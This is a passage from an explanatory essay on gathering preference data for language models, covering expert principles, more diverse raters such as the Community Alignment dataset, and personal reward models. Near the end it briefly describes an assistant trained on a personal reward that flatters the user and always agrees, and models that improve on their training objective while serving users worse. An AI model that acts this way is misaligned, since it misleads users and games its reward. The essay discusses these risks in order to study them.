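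Developers can save money by asking experts for principles and examples instead of votes. *Weaver* (2024), which presents a family of models for creative writing, collected one text that followed each principle and one that broke it, with explanations. It then altered good responses to break a principle and used each original and its altered version as a preference pair. This makes it clear why one response is better, but the principles can themselves reward immediate appeal. One of *Weaver*'s principles requires some kinds of content to encourage readers to comment and interact.

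Expert votes wouldn't prevent amplification either. As the earlier calculation for literary prose showed, changing the raters only changes which taste dominates. A fair test would be to train two copies of one model on the same pairs, one with experts' choices and the other with ordinary readers' choices, and have new experts and new ordinary readers judge the results. None of the studies described here includes such a test.

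#### More varied people need more varied choices

Recruiting a wider range of people has a different limitation, because raters can only choose among the responses they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone grieving. Their preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, the models' answers together matched only 41% of people's preferences.

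When a model wrote four separate responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time on average. Asking it for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single prompt raised this to 60%. For values that emphasise economic and physical security, the share rose from 30% to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models towards different values using prompts, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. All four methods struggled with the PRISM dataset's responses, which came from 21 models, but improved greatly with responses that a single model had written as a varied set. The lack of variety among candidate responses was therefore part of the problem, and adding more raters would not have solved it.

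The researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, which helps separate real disagreement from individual mistakes. Collecting so many judgements costs more than asking one person about each pair. The dataset helps models learn different values, but it doesn't measure whether their answers become more original. If a developer combines all the votes into one reward, training can still favour whatever is broadly acceptable.

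#### A reward for each person

Personal reward models avoid this averaging by predicting what each user would choose. But the PRISM data showed that it is hard to learn a person's taste from few choices.

A model trained to personalise its help can still treat different users the same way. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask users about their preferences before helping with a medical reasoning task. The model asked eight users the same three questions in the same order, although their preferences all differed. One wanted creativity and analogies, for example, and another wanted rigour and citations.

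*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model can improve on its training objective while its responses become worse for the individual user. The risk grows when developers build preference pairs by comparing different users' texts or generate them automatically, because the model can then learn mainly superficial features of style.

A personal reward based on quick reactions could also make flattery worse. Someone who always approves of agreement would get an assistant that always agrees, with no ratings from other people to counteract this. Combining personal rewards with the hindsight feedback described earlier might reduce this risk. The title of *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another reason to avoid rewarding agreement, which is that removing the habit makes models more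 creative.

Even accurate personal rewards wouldn't guarantee variety for any one person. A model could tell one user the mugging joke and another the cold-brew joke every time they asked.
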